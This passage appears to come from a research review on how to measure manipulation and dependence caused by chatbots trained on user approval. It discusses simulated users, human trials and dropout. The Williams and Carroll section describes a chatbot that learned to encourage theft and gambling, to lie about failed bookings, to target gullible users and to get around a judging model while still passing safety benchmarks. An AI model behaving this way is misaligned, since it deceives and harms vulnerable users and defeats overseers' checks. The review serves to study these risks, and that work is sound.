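The researchers tested whether optimisation makes the problem worse. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they generated up to 32 replies and selected the one scored highest by a standard preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. This preference model also rewarded honesty and harmlessness, so optimising for raw thumbs-ups could have a different effect. The result suggests that a restriction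 which only replaced raw ratings with such a model might leave the problem in place.

Much of this behaviour may not be manipulation. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. If a person freely asks to be told what to do, whether they have been harmed depends partly on what they would think about it later.

### Telling manipulation from learning

Comparing the restricted and unrestricted arms can show that user-facing optimisation changed what people want, but not that it did so by manipulating them, because training on ratings can also make a chatbot clearer or more informative. Five practical measures can help, although each has a serious weakness.

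Before anyone uses the chatbot, experimenters can ask participants to list what they hope to be doing in six months and which changes in themselves they would welcome. But people often have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. We can't tell from her original request whether she has given in to temptation or sensibly relaxed her rule. A trial can compare groups without settling this for each person. If the restricted and unrestricted versions give equally accurate information but more people abandon their goals with the unrestricted one, learning is a poor explanation for the difference.

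Another option is to let people choose between the system and alternatives. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four language models side by side, in random positions on the screen, and ranked them. Such a ranking shows what people like now, but someone manipulated by a chatbot may well choose that chatbot. The best way to address this problem is to offer both arms the same choice after the trial, such as an hour with a counsellor or an hour with a chatbot neither group has used. A difference between the arms would show that the assigned version had changed what people choose, even if everyone was happy with their choice.

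Regret is harder to explain away as satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives and then expressed regret to it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and successful manipulation may leave none. People also regret good decisions that turn out badly, though randomisation should make such bad luck about equally common in both arms. Experimenters can catch regret that emerges slowly by asking everyone again months later, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. Even then, counting the users who express regret probably underestimates how many were manipulated.

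Informed endorsement is the measure closest to the definition of manipulation, which depends on what the person would endorse on reflection. Experimenters show participants extracts from their own conversations, explain how the developer trained the system, and ask whether they are glad about any change in what they want. They should do this at the end of the trial, because it could affect any later answers. One problem is that a change in what participants want may also change how they judge it. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI persuasion worked despite disclosure, and in which warnings did not protect people from a biased writing assistant. The explanation can also push people the other way, since those told that an app was built to keep them talking may start to resent harmless conversations. Experimenters can reduce this reaction by describing both training methods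 to everyone in the same neutral words and asking for a judgement before revealing which version each person had.

Finally, outside judges can read the conversations without knowing which arm of the trial each came from. They haven't been talking to the chatbot for six months, so it has had less chance to shape their standards. But they have their own values, and a religious judge and a secular one may disagree about whether a user's new faith is a loss. Judges will agree more often if they assess the chatbot's methods instead of the user's new preferences. They can check whether it made false claims, tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, or repeatedly discouraged a goal the user had stated. Using judges with varied views can show how much the verdict depends on who is judging.

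A good main outcome for a trial is the share of people in each arm who gave up a goal they had recorded beforehand and who, after the full explanation, wish they had kept it. This would count the choir man if he objected after seeing the whole exchange. It would miss him if the app had convinced him so thoroughly that he still approved, so the trial should also report how many people in each arm gave up their goals, whatever they said afterwards.

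## Simulated users built from language models

A trial that measures manipulation has to expose people to a chatbot that may manipulate them. Researchers can avoid this with simulated users, which are language models that play a person in conversation with the system under test. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. Researchers write a profile of the user, with details such as age, job, problem and character, or have a language model infer from a real conversation what the user wanted.
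2. A language model plays that user for a set number of turns, reading each of the chatbot's replies and answering it.
3. To study a training method, the researchers also have a language model rate the replies as that user would. They train the chatbot on the ratings and repeat the process with the new version.
4. People or another language model score the transcripts for lies, flattery and other harmful behaviour.

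To test a restriction, a developer can train a restricted and an unrestricted version of a chatbot against the same simulated users. Each simulated user can talk to both versions from the same starting point, which no real person can do. The method is inexpensive to repeat and exposes nobody to harm, so no one loses money if, for example, the chatbot urges a simulated gambler to keep betting.

### How simulated approval produced manipulation

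Williams and Carroll used this method to study what happens when developers optimise a language model for user feedback. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on simulated feedback in four settings:

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage it |
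| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

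Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for conversations of one or two turns. A language model, in most settings another copy of Llama, took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the thumbs-ups and fewer like the thumbs-downs, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

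Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under this training.

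The proposed rule that a reply should earn credit only within the current session would not have prevented the harm on its own, because the experiments already met it. The team also tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten turns. Training became unstable and the harm did not increase much, so the results can't show whether longer horizons are more dangerous.

The experiment with only 2% vulnerable users modified the therapy setting so that most users gave sensible feedback. Vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. After training on this mix, the chatbot encouraged harmful habits only in the vulnerable users.

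In follow-up experiments, the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even without the word "gullible" to identify them. Half the users were vulnerable, and the team varied the clue that set them apart. When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to identify vulnerable users from the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

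The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. To see the problem, an inspector would have had to test it on conversations like those in its training.

### Adding safety training or a judge

Williams and Carroll then tried two safeguards that resemble proposed restrictions. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

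The other safeguard was a judging model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The team tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The judge often reduced the harm, but no version clearly worked best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let these replies through, even though its instructions stated that the user couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding an error was deceptive.

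In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from the borderline ones that remained. A veto that blocks replies before users see them might do better, since it would keep working after training. It would still miss subtle steering that the judge can't recognise.

These experiments used models from 2024. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the related problem of misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. Tests of newer models often examine finished chatbots instead of a training method. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for manipulation, with GPT-4o playing the user. Such a test can't show whether training on user approval caused any manipulation it finds.

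### Weaknesses that the researcher writes in

Williams and Carroll created simulated users who reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them, so one could object that the result was built into the design. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. But they say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, which requires only that a small share of real users would give such feedback.

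This answer is convincing as far as it goes, because much of what happened was not in the script. Nobody told the chatbot how to recognise vulnerable users or suggested talking people out of their bookings, and its safety training could have held up for longer than a few cycles. The experiments therefore give real information about the training method. How many people it would harm also depends on the people:

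People harmed = N × p × q × h

where

- N is the number of users;
- p is the share of users who have the weakness;
- q is the chance that the system exploits the weakness when it is present;
- h is the chance that this harms the person.

A simulation can estimate q, the probability that a chatbot exploits a weakness in a user who has it, but not how many users have the weakness or how often exploiting it harms them. Suppose a simulation shows that a restriction lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1 in a chatbot with ten million users. If 2% of users have the weakness and exploiting it harms half of them, the restriction prevents 80,000 cases of harm. If 0.02% have it and exploiting it harms one in a hundred, the restriction prevents 16.

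A bad result in simulation is more informative than a good one. If the restricted chatbot still manipulates simulated users, the training probably still rewards manipulation, and the developer should fix that before recruiting real users. A chatbot that behaves well in simulation may still manipulate real users, because they may have weaknesses that nobody wrote into the simulated users' profiles.

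The effects of months of use are even harder to simulate. A language model doesn't sleep or have friends, so any change in the simulated person's life has to come from a script, a rule or the model's prediction of how such a person would behave. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to one-sided attachment, uses a script in which the simulated user expresses appreciation in the early turns and a genuine connection in the middle ones, and by the end treats the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. This can show whether a chatbot encourages attachment, but the script makes the attachment grow even if the chatbot responds coldly.

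*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) shows how a rule in a simulation can become circular. Each simulated student has a dependence score between 0 and 1. A student whose score reaches 0.40 sends the chatbot a fixed message saying that they feel calmest when talking to it. A language model then processes the exchange, which is labelled "dependence", and may raise the score again. In one run with an affirming chatbot, it added about 0.42 each time, enough to raise a student's score from 0.40 to the maximum in two consultations. Nine students ended at the maximum. The study presents its results as hypotheses to test on real students.

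Researchers who audit chatbots for mental-health risks also write the vulnerability into the simulated user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and insecure attachment, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each of the 30 resulting profiles was run against nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on and was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least and Grok 4 the most. The model playing the user was also instructed to provoke a safety failure, so the scores compare how easily the chatbots can be pushed into concerning behaviour. They don't estimate how often patients encounter it.

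### PRISM-X: people and their simulated twins

*PRISM-X* ran the same experiment on real people and on simulations of them. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot replies for an earlier project called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1;
- the same model with further training on everyone's PRISM ratings;
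- a model trained on those ratings that also adapted to each participant's own ratings;
- a Llama model that received a written description of the participant but no further training.

Participants discussed a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional well-being. On a 100-point scale, they rated both models trained on PRISM ratings above the ordinary model, the personalised one by 5.8 points and the one trained on pooled ratings by 4.3 points. They rated the model with a written description 3.6 points below the ordinary model.

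GPT-5.4 then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend more than a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Multiplying each increase by its association with ratings gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. This split is approximate because it relies on associations, but it suggests that discarding the ratings would remove a useful gain in specificity along with the sycophancy.

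This is good evidence from real people that training on short-term ratings makes a model more sycophantic. It doesn't show that the extra sycophancy harmed anyone, because the experiment took an average of 52 minutes and did not measure later dependence.

GPT-4o simulated each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted. In one condition it read the participant's real conversations and then ranked the four models. In the other it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The models' simulated and real popularity correlated closely, at 0.99 and 0.98. However, each correlation is based on only four models, and the simulation that used the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

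The simulations did much worse for individual people. The first two rows below compare each simulated ranking with the real participant's. In those rows, the "real people" column shows how well participants' own ratings matched their rankings, which is a realistic upper limit for the simulations.

| Measure | Real people | Simulation reading real conversations | Simulation holding its own conversations |
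|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the ranking (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Same favourite model (chance is 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Chose the model in the first position as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Chose the model in the last position as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only real people raised some sensitive subjects, such as abortion. Simulated users resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when discussing emotional well-being, the subject on which a test for dependence most needs variety. On ten-point scales, their messages scored higher than real people's for sycophancy towards the chatbot (3.4 against 1.2) and lower for naturalness (2.3 against 7.3).

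Simulated conversations developed differently from real ones, and this is the most serious problem for testing a restriction. With real people, sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other. When a user became one point more sycophantic, the chatbot's next reply was on average 0.15 points more sycophantic. With simulated users, the chatbot became slightly less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulation could therefore miss the kind of escalation that a restriction is meant to prevent.

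Chatbot replies were also 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users than with real ones, nearly as much as the 0.50 points that training on ratings added. A developer comparing two versions should therefore test both with simulated users or both with real ones.

### Do newer simulators come closer?

Newer models have problems similar to those of GPT-4o with a short profile, which is a fairly basic simulator. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with people in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It sorted conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with 0 meaning no difference. Two sets of real users differed by 0.02 on writing tasks. GPT-5.4 differed from real users by 0.48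 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.47. Larger models were not consistently better, but combining simulators with different habits reduced the difference.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and it rarely sent short messages. The AI agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who gave more information at the start and complained less. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also finds that simulated users are more easily satisfied and give more positive feedback than real users.

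Simulated users who respond differently from real people could bias a test of a restriction in either direction. If a simulated user is pleased with almost any reply, flattery wins little extra approval, so the chatbot is less likely to learn it and unrestricted training may look safer than it is. But a simulated user who is unusually warm and open may draw the chatbot into intimacy that most people would never invite, making unrestricted training look more harmful than it is.

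Better prompts don't reliably make simulated users more realistic. *AutoSim* (2026) tried several prompts to make simulated search users write more like real ones. Given one real and one simulated session, a classifier could still tell them apart at least 85% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

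Training a simulator on real users' messages is more promising than telling a language model to act as a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant against a model told to act as a user and a second against a model trained on WildChat users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant beat the original assistant only 51% of the time, although its scores with its own simulator had risen. The second won 58% of the time.

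The rewards in this study came from judges of quality, not from simulated approval, but the result suggests a risk for tests of restrictions. An unrestricted chatbot trained against a role-playing model may learn what works on that model instead of what works on people. Developers should at least check whether the manipulation also works on simulators that weren't used in training.

### Optimising for engagement before anyone uses the product

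Companies can also use simulation to predict engagement. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that estimates the result of an A/B test before any user sees the new version. Each candidate chatbot answers prompts from past conversations, and a classifier predicts whether the user would return within six hours. A formula then converts the classifier's scores into a predicted change in engagement over a week.

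The main version of the system uses no simulated users. In a separate study, the team had a simulated user continue each conversation after the chatbot's first reply. With 1,000 conversations, the F1 score for predicting A/B results rose from 68% with no simulated turns to 82% with three, then fell to 76% with eight. The benefit is uncertain. In a larger set of comparisons, three turns raised the score by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

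A tool like this could cheaply estimate how much a restriction would reduce engagement, although it may be less accurate for that purpose. In the main system's latest test, the F1 score was 97% when the two chatbots came from different capability tiers but 67% when they came from the same tier, as restricted and unrestricted versions normally would. Greater accuracy wouldn't let the tool detect hidden harm, because it predicts only engagement, which Li and colleagues stress is not the same as users' welfare.

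These methods also create a loophole, because a company barred from choosing releases by their A/B engagement results could choose them by predicted engagement instead. Developers can also train on simulated approval. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants performed better when their reward came directly from the user simulator than from a separate judge. If a developer builds such a simulator from its users' past messages, optimising for the simulator's approval could teach the chatbot much the same behaviour as optimising for the users' approval. A restriction should therefore cover predicted and simulated signals as well as real ones.

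### Calibrating simulators on trial data

The strongest argument for simulation is that it could extend human trials. A trial can test only a few versions of a chatbot, but a simulator that reproduced the trial's results could help a developer screen dozens of reward weights and choose which to try on people next.

The developer would need to train such a simulator on both conversations from a randomised trial and participants' repeated answers about dependence, sleep and what they want. The simulator should then predict results it has not seen. If a trial used reward weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the developer could train the simulator on the arms at 0 and 0.3 and have it predict the dependence scores at 0.1. The developer should mainly check whether it predicts the differences between the arms correctly, because a simulator could match the average score and still miss the effect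 of the restriction. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it.

Sounding human is a weaker test. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains simulators to write messages that a judge can't distinguish from real ones, but leaves open whether the reasoning behind the messages is humanlike. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the realism of the simulated conversations 4.15 out of 5 on average. *VERA-MH* (2026), another mental-health test, warns that it is unclear what clinicians should compare such conversations with. The transcripts they know best come from talk therapy, and people are usually much more direct with chatbots.

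A simulator that behaves like real users in one setting may not do so in another. On Mehri and colleagues' coding tasks, the simulator HumanLM-opinion matched real users about as closely as the best general models did. On the customer-service tasks, it scored only 46.9 out of 100 for realism, while the best simulator scored 76.0 and real people 92.7. A developer would therefore need to calibrate a simulator of people seeking companionship or emotional support on trials of that kind of use.

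Calibration is also hardest for vulnerable users, who matter most. Even a large trial may include few of them, leaving very little data on how they change. If the trial lasted six months, nobody can check the simulator's predictions for the second year until real people have used the chatbot for two years.

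## Trials with recruited participants

Testing how weeks of conversation with a chatbot affect people requires human participants. Researchers usually pay volunteers to use a particular chatbot on a schedule and survey them during the trial. They can ask directly about loneliness, attachment and advice-seeking, which ratings and visit counts don't measure.

### How a trial runs

Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for money. It can supply a sample that matches the national census on age, gender and ethnicity, although the sample still includes only people who take paid surveys. Participants complete a first survey, and a computer then assigns them to trial arms.

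Participants then use the chatbot on a set schedule. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, they talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They chose a topic from a menu, rated the chatbot after each conversation and answered a longer survey about attachment every Friday. At the end they repeated the health questionnaires from the first survey, so the researchers could adjust for each person's starting point.

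Kirk's team ran a second trial, in which 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later. This helps separate the effects of repeated use from those of one conversation. The main trial had no such follow-up, so we can't tell how long its effects lasted.

### Assigned conditions and chosen use

Fang and colleagues studied 981 people in the four-week ChatGPT trial run by MIT and OpenAI. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. That made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

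In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a revised account of the trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The conditions did change how both the chatbot and its users behaved in conversation.

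The revision supersedes the first version's finding that people with personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent. That finding relied on adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. The topic can affect how long people talk, so adjusting for that time can create a difference between groups or hide one.

People who used ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in, but they had chosen to use it more rather than being assigned to. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues made this objection to the first version, and it applies equally to the revised one. People who were already lonely or distressed may simply have talked to ChatGPT for longer.

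Ophir and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to use the chatbot for longer or shorter periods, which would solve the problem. They also suggest analysing how much each person's loneliness changed instead of their final score, but that wouldn't solve it. Fang and colleagues had already adjusted for the starting score, and with that adjustment the two methods give exactly the same estimate for time spent.

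The trial isn't strong evidence of safety either. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the five minutes requested, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Ophir and colleagues, who doubt the claims of harm, warn that four weeks is too short to reveal ingrained dependence and that vulnerable people may react differently. The four outcomes may also have missed effects such as the one Shi and colleagues found in the same trial, where people with personal topics came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for discussing personal matters.

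### Appeal that fades while attachment grows

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make Llama 3.1 more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, at five strengths from −1 to +1. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal. About 400 people used each version. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

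Steering has a practical advantage over instructing a model to be warm or cold, because participants can't easily undo it. In a check with simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", the steered models' behaviour moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given their personality in a prompt.

In the first session, people rated the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A company that surveyed users after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth nearly threefold.

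Attachment followed a different course. The researchers measured separation distress, meaning sadness that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, people with warm versions scored 6 points higher on it. It rose in every arm, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with warmer versions. The evidence that it rose faster is fairly weak (p = 0.045), since a difference at least this large would appear 4.5% of the time if there were no real effect.

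The warm versions also increased demand for AI companionship. When the trial ended, their users rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek it in future (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

Engagement, attachment and future demand peaked at a strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because so much friendliness from a machine put people off. Kirk's team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at +0.28, which is fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

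### The goodbye test

Kirk's team also tested attachment through behaviour, by letting participants say goodbye to the chatbot in unpaid time at the end of the study. After a month of conversations, 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in the single-session group, which implies that roughly 28% of that group said goodbye too, presumably many of them out of politeness. The higher rate after a month fits with growing attachment, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

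The comparison between warm and cold versions was less clear. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm chatbot but also fairly common with the coldest one, and the average difference between warm and cold was not significant (p = 0.39). An evaluation of a restriction that uses this test should give it to some randomly chosen participants after their first session. Comparing them with participants who take it at the end would show how much the goodbye rate rises with use in each arm, beyond what politeness explains.

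### The effect on well-being and the "dependency profile"

The warm versions made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but using them for a month made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. Compared with the cold versions, the effect was 0.00 SD on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in favour of the warm versions on social health (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

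These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects over four weeks, but not serious harm to a few people. One user in 25 could have ended up a standard deviation worse off, and the average for emotional health would still fall within its interval.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated politics (interval 0.01 to 0.11). Compared with people who had a single session, the political group was better off and the emotional group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed out on a benefit rather than been directly harmed. The comparison with the single-session group was not randomised either.

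The most alarming result is the estimate of one extra "dependency profile", meaning rising sadness at parting and falling enjoyment, for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for this is weak. The p-value was 0.025 on a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, which implies a 95% interval from almost zero to about 8.7 percentage points around the estimate of 4.3 points (one in 23). The true effect could therefore be negligible or as large as one person in 12.

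The result is stronger for people who used a warm version and discussed emotional topics. Compared with those who debated politics with a cold version, they had one extra case for every 11 people (p = 0.002), with an implied interval of about 3 to 15 percentage points. But people fit the profile only if their enjoyment falls, and enjoyment fell with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones. More users of a warm chatbot would therefore fit the profile even if its novelty had simply worn off.

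### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of sycophancy with 1,364 American adults. Three arms used GPT-4o with different instructions, and a fourth had no chatbot. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views. The neutral version gave several perspectives, and a second step removed any remaining flattering language. The challenging version pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

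Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The trial therefore shows the effect of sycophancy on topics where it matters most, and the effect across all chatbot conversations would probably be smaller.

| Outcome | Sycophantic version compared with neutral | Difference in SD | p-value |
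|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 | 0.30 |
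| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 | 0.26 |

By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask those closest to them. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because the AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, which made human company seem less special. That is plausible, but the trial doesn't test it directly, because the researchers did not randomise how well understood people felt.

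Advice-seeking was one of four primary outcomes, and the other three did not change. The team had listed social satisfaction in advance, but only as an exploratory measure. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for both positive results are still below 0.05, but not by much. Another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on these results.

The trial also can't show whether sycophancy lowered social satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it, because people without a chatbot answered only the first and last of the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction and advice-seeking. In a test of a restriction, participants in every arm, including one with no chatbot, should answer the same questions on the same dates.

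A company that judged these versions by its users' reactions would have chosen the sycophantic one. Participants found its conversations more helpful and felt better after them. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, but they tended to say it understood them best.

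### Changing a product without the company's help

Researchers can also change a real product from outside. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a browser extension built by Stray and colleagues sent the posts in people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before people saw them. The control group's posts also went through the server, but it didn't change them. The server returned every feed after half a second, so that a slower feed couldn't reveal who was receiving the treatment or discourage them from using the feed.

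The experiment lasted six months, much longer than the chatbot trials, and participants used social media as they normally would. The researchers named ten primary outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: affective polarisation, users' experiences on the platforms and time spent. Across the five new rankings, participants' ratings of their own party and the other one moved an average of 1.5 points closer together on a 100-point scale. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points.

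They found no effect on well-being, empathy towards the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news stories didn't increase people's knowledge of the news, though it was one of the two rankings that each significantly reduced polarisation on their own.

These effects may understate what the rankings could do. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people could qualify with as little as 30% of their social media use on one. Participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Their friends' feeds and the incentives of people who write popular posts also stayed the same.

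A similar extension could put a veto model between a commercial chatbot and its users, blocking flattering replies or requesting new ones. Outside researchers could then test this restriction without the developer's permission, at least for people who use the chatbot in a browser. They couldn't use the extension to test the effects of training the chatbot differently.

### A year of Character.AI without random assignment

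Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer than any of these trials did. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They didn't tell anyone which app to use or how much to use it, so the study describes ordinary use.

People who used the app heavily at the start tended to use it more at follow-up, both for companionship and for sharing personal matters. Heavier use at follow-up was associated with lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human company.

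The data fit that account but can't establish it, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey. Suppose a woman moves to a new city between the surveys. She loses touch with her friends, feels worse and starts spending her evenings on Character.AI. Her answers would strengthen all the associations that Zhang and colleagues found, although the app caused none of her problems. Early use also didn't directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use.

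Randomly assigning some people to a restricted version would have ruled out this explanation, because similar numbers of people in each arm would have moved to a new city. The study is still valuable because it was long enough to show that intensive use can persist for a year, and that 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using the app. A four-week trial can't show who will later stop.

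### Who drops out

The longer studies lost far more people than the short ones, in which participants earned money for regular sessions:

| Study | Length | Who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, daily conversations | 4 weeks | 1,820 of 2,028 (90%) reached the final session |
| Kirk and colleagues, single session | About a month | 87% of 1,506 returned |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot arms | 3 weeks | 84% completed all 12 sessions |
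| Ibrahim and colleagues, no chatbot | 3 weeks | 90% completed both surveys |
| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | 3,739 of 9,386 (40%) answered the last survey |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 439 of 1,182 (37%) answered the second survey |

Dropout makes estimates less precise and can also bias them. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each arm, and 30 people in the unrestricted arm and 20 in the restricted arm lose control of their use and suffer for it. Then 100 people drop out of each arm. If those who leave include ten of the 30 affected people in the unrestricted arm but none of the 20 in the restricted arm, 20 of the remaining 900 people in each arm are affected. The results show no difference between the arms, even though their dropout rates are the same.

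Researchers often report that dropout did not differ significantly between arms, including the teams led by Kirk, Ibrahim and Stray. This suggests that similar numbers of people left each arm, but the kinds of people who left may still have differed. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the test evidently compares only the three chatbot arms, since the reported p-value of 0.36 is what a test of three groups would give. People without a chatbot also had much less to do, so comparisons with them need extra care.

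In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, which is an unusually large early loss. Leaving out those who removed it within a week does not bias the comparison, because nobody's feed changed for at least 14 days after sign-up, so the treatment couldn't have influenced who left. Any chatbot trial could do the same by giving everyone the same version for the first two weeks, but that version would have to be a model that had not been trained on user signals.

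The later losses are more worrying, especially for outcomes that only a survey can measure. When the final survey opened, 5,294 people still had the extension, so the researchers had records of behaviour for many people who never answered it.

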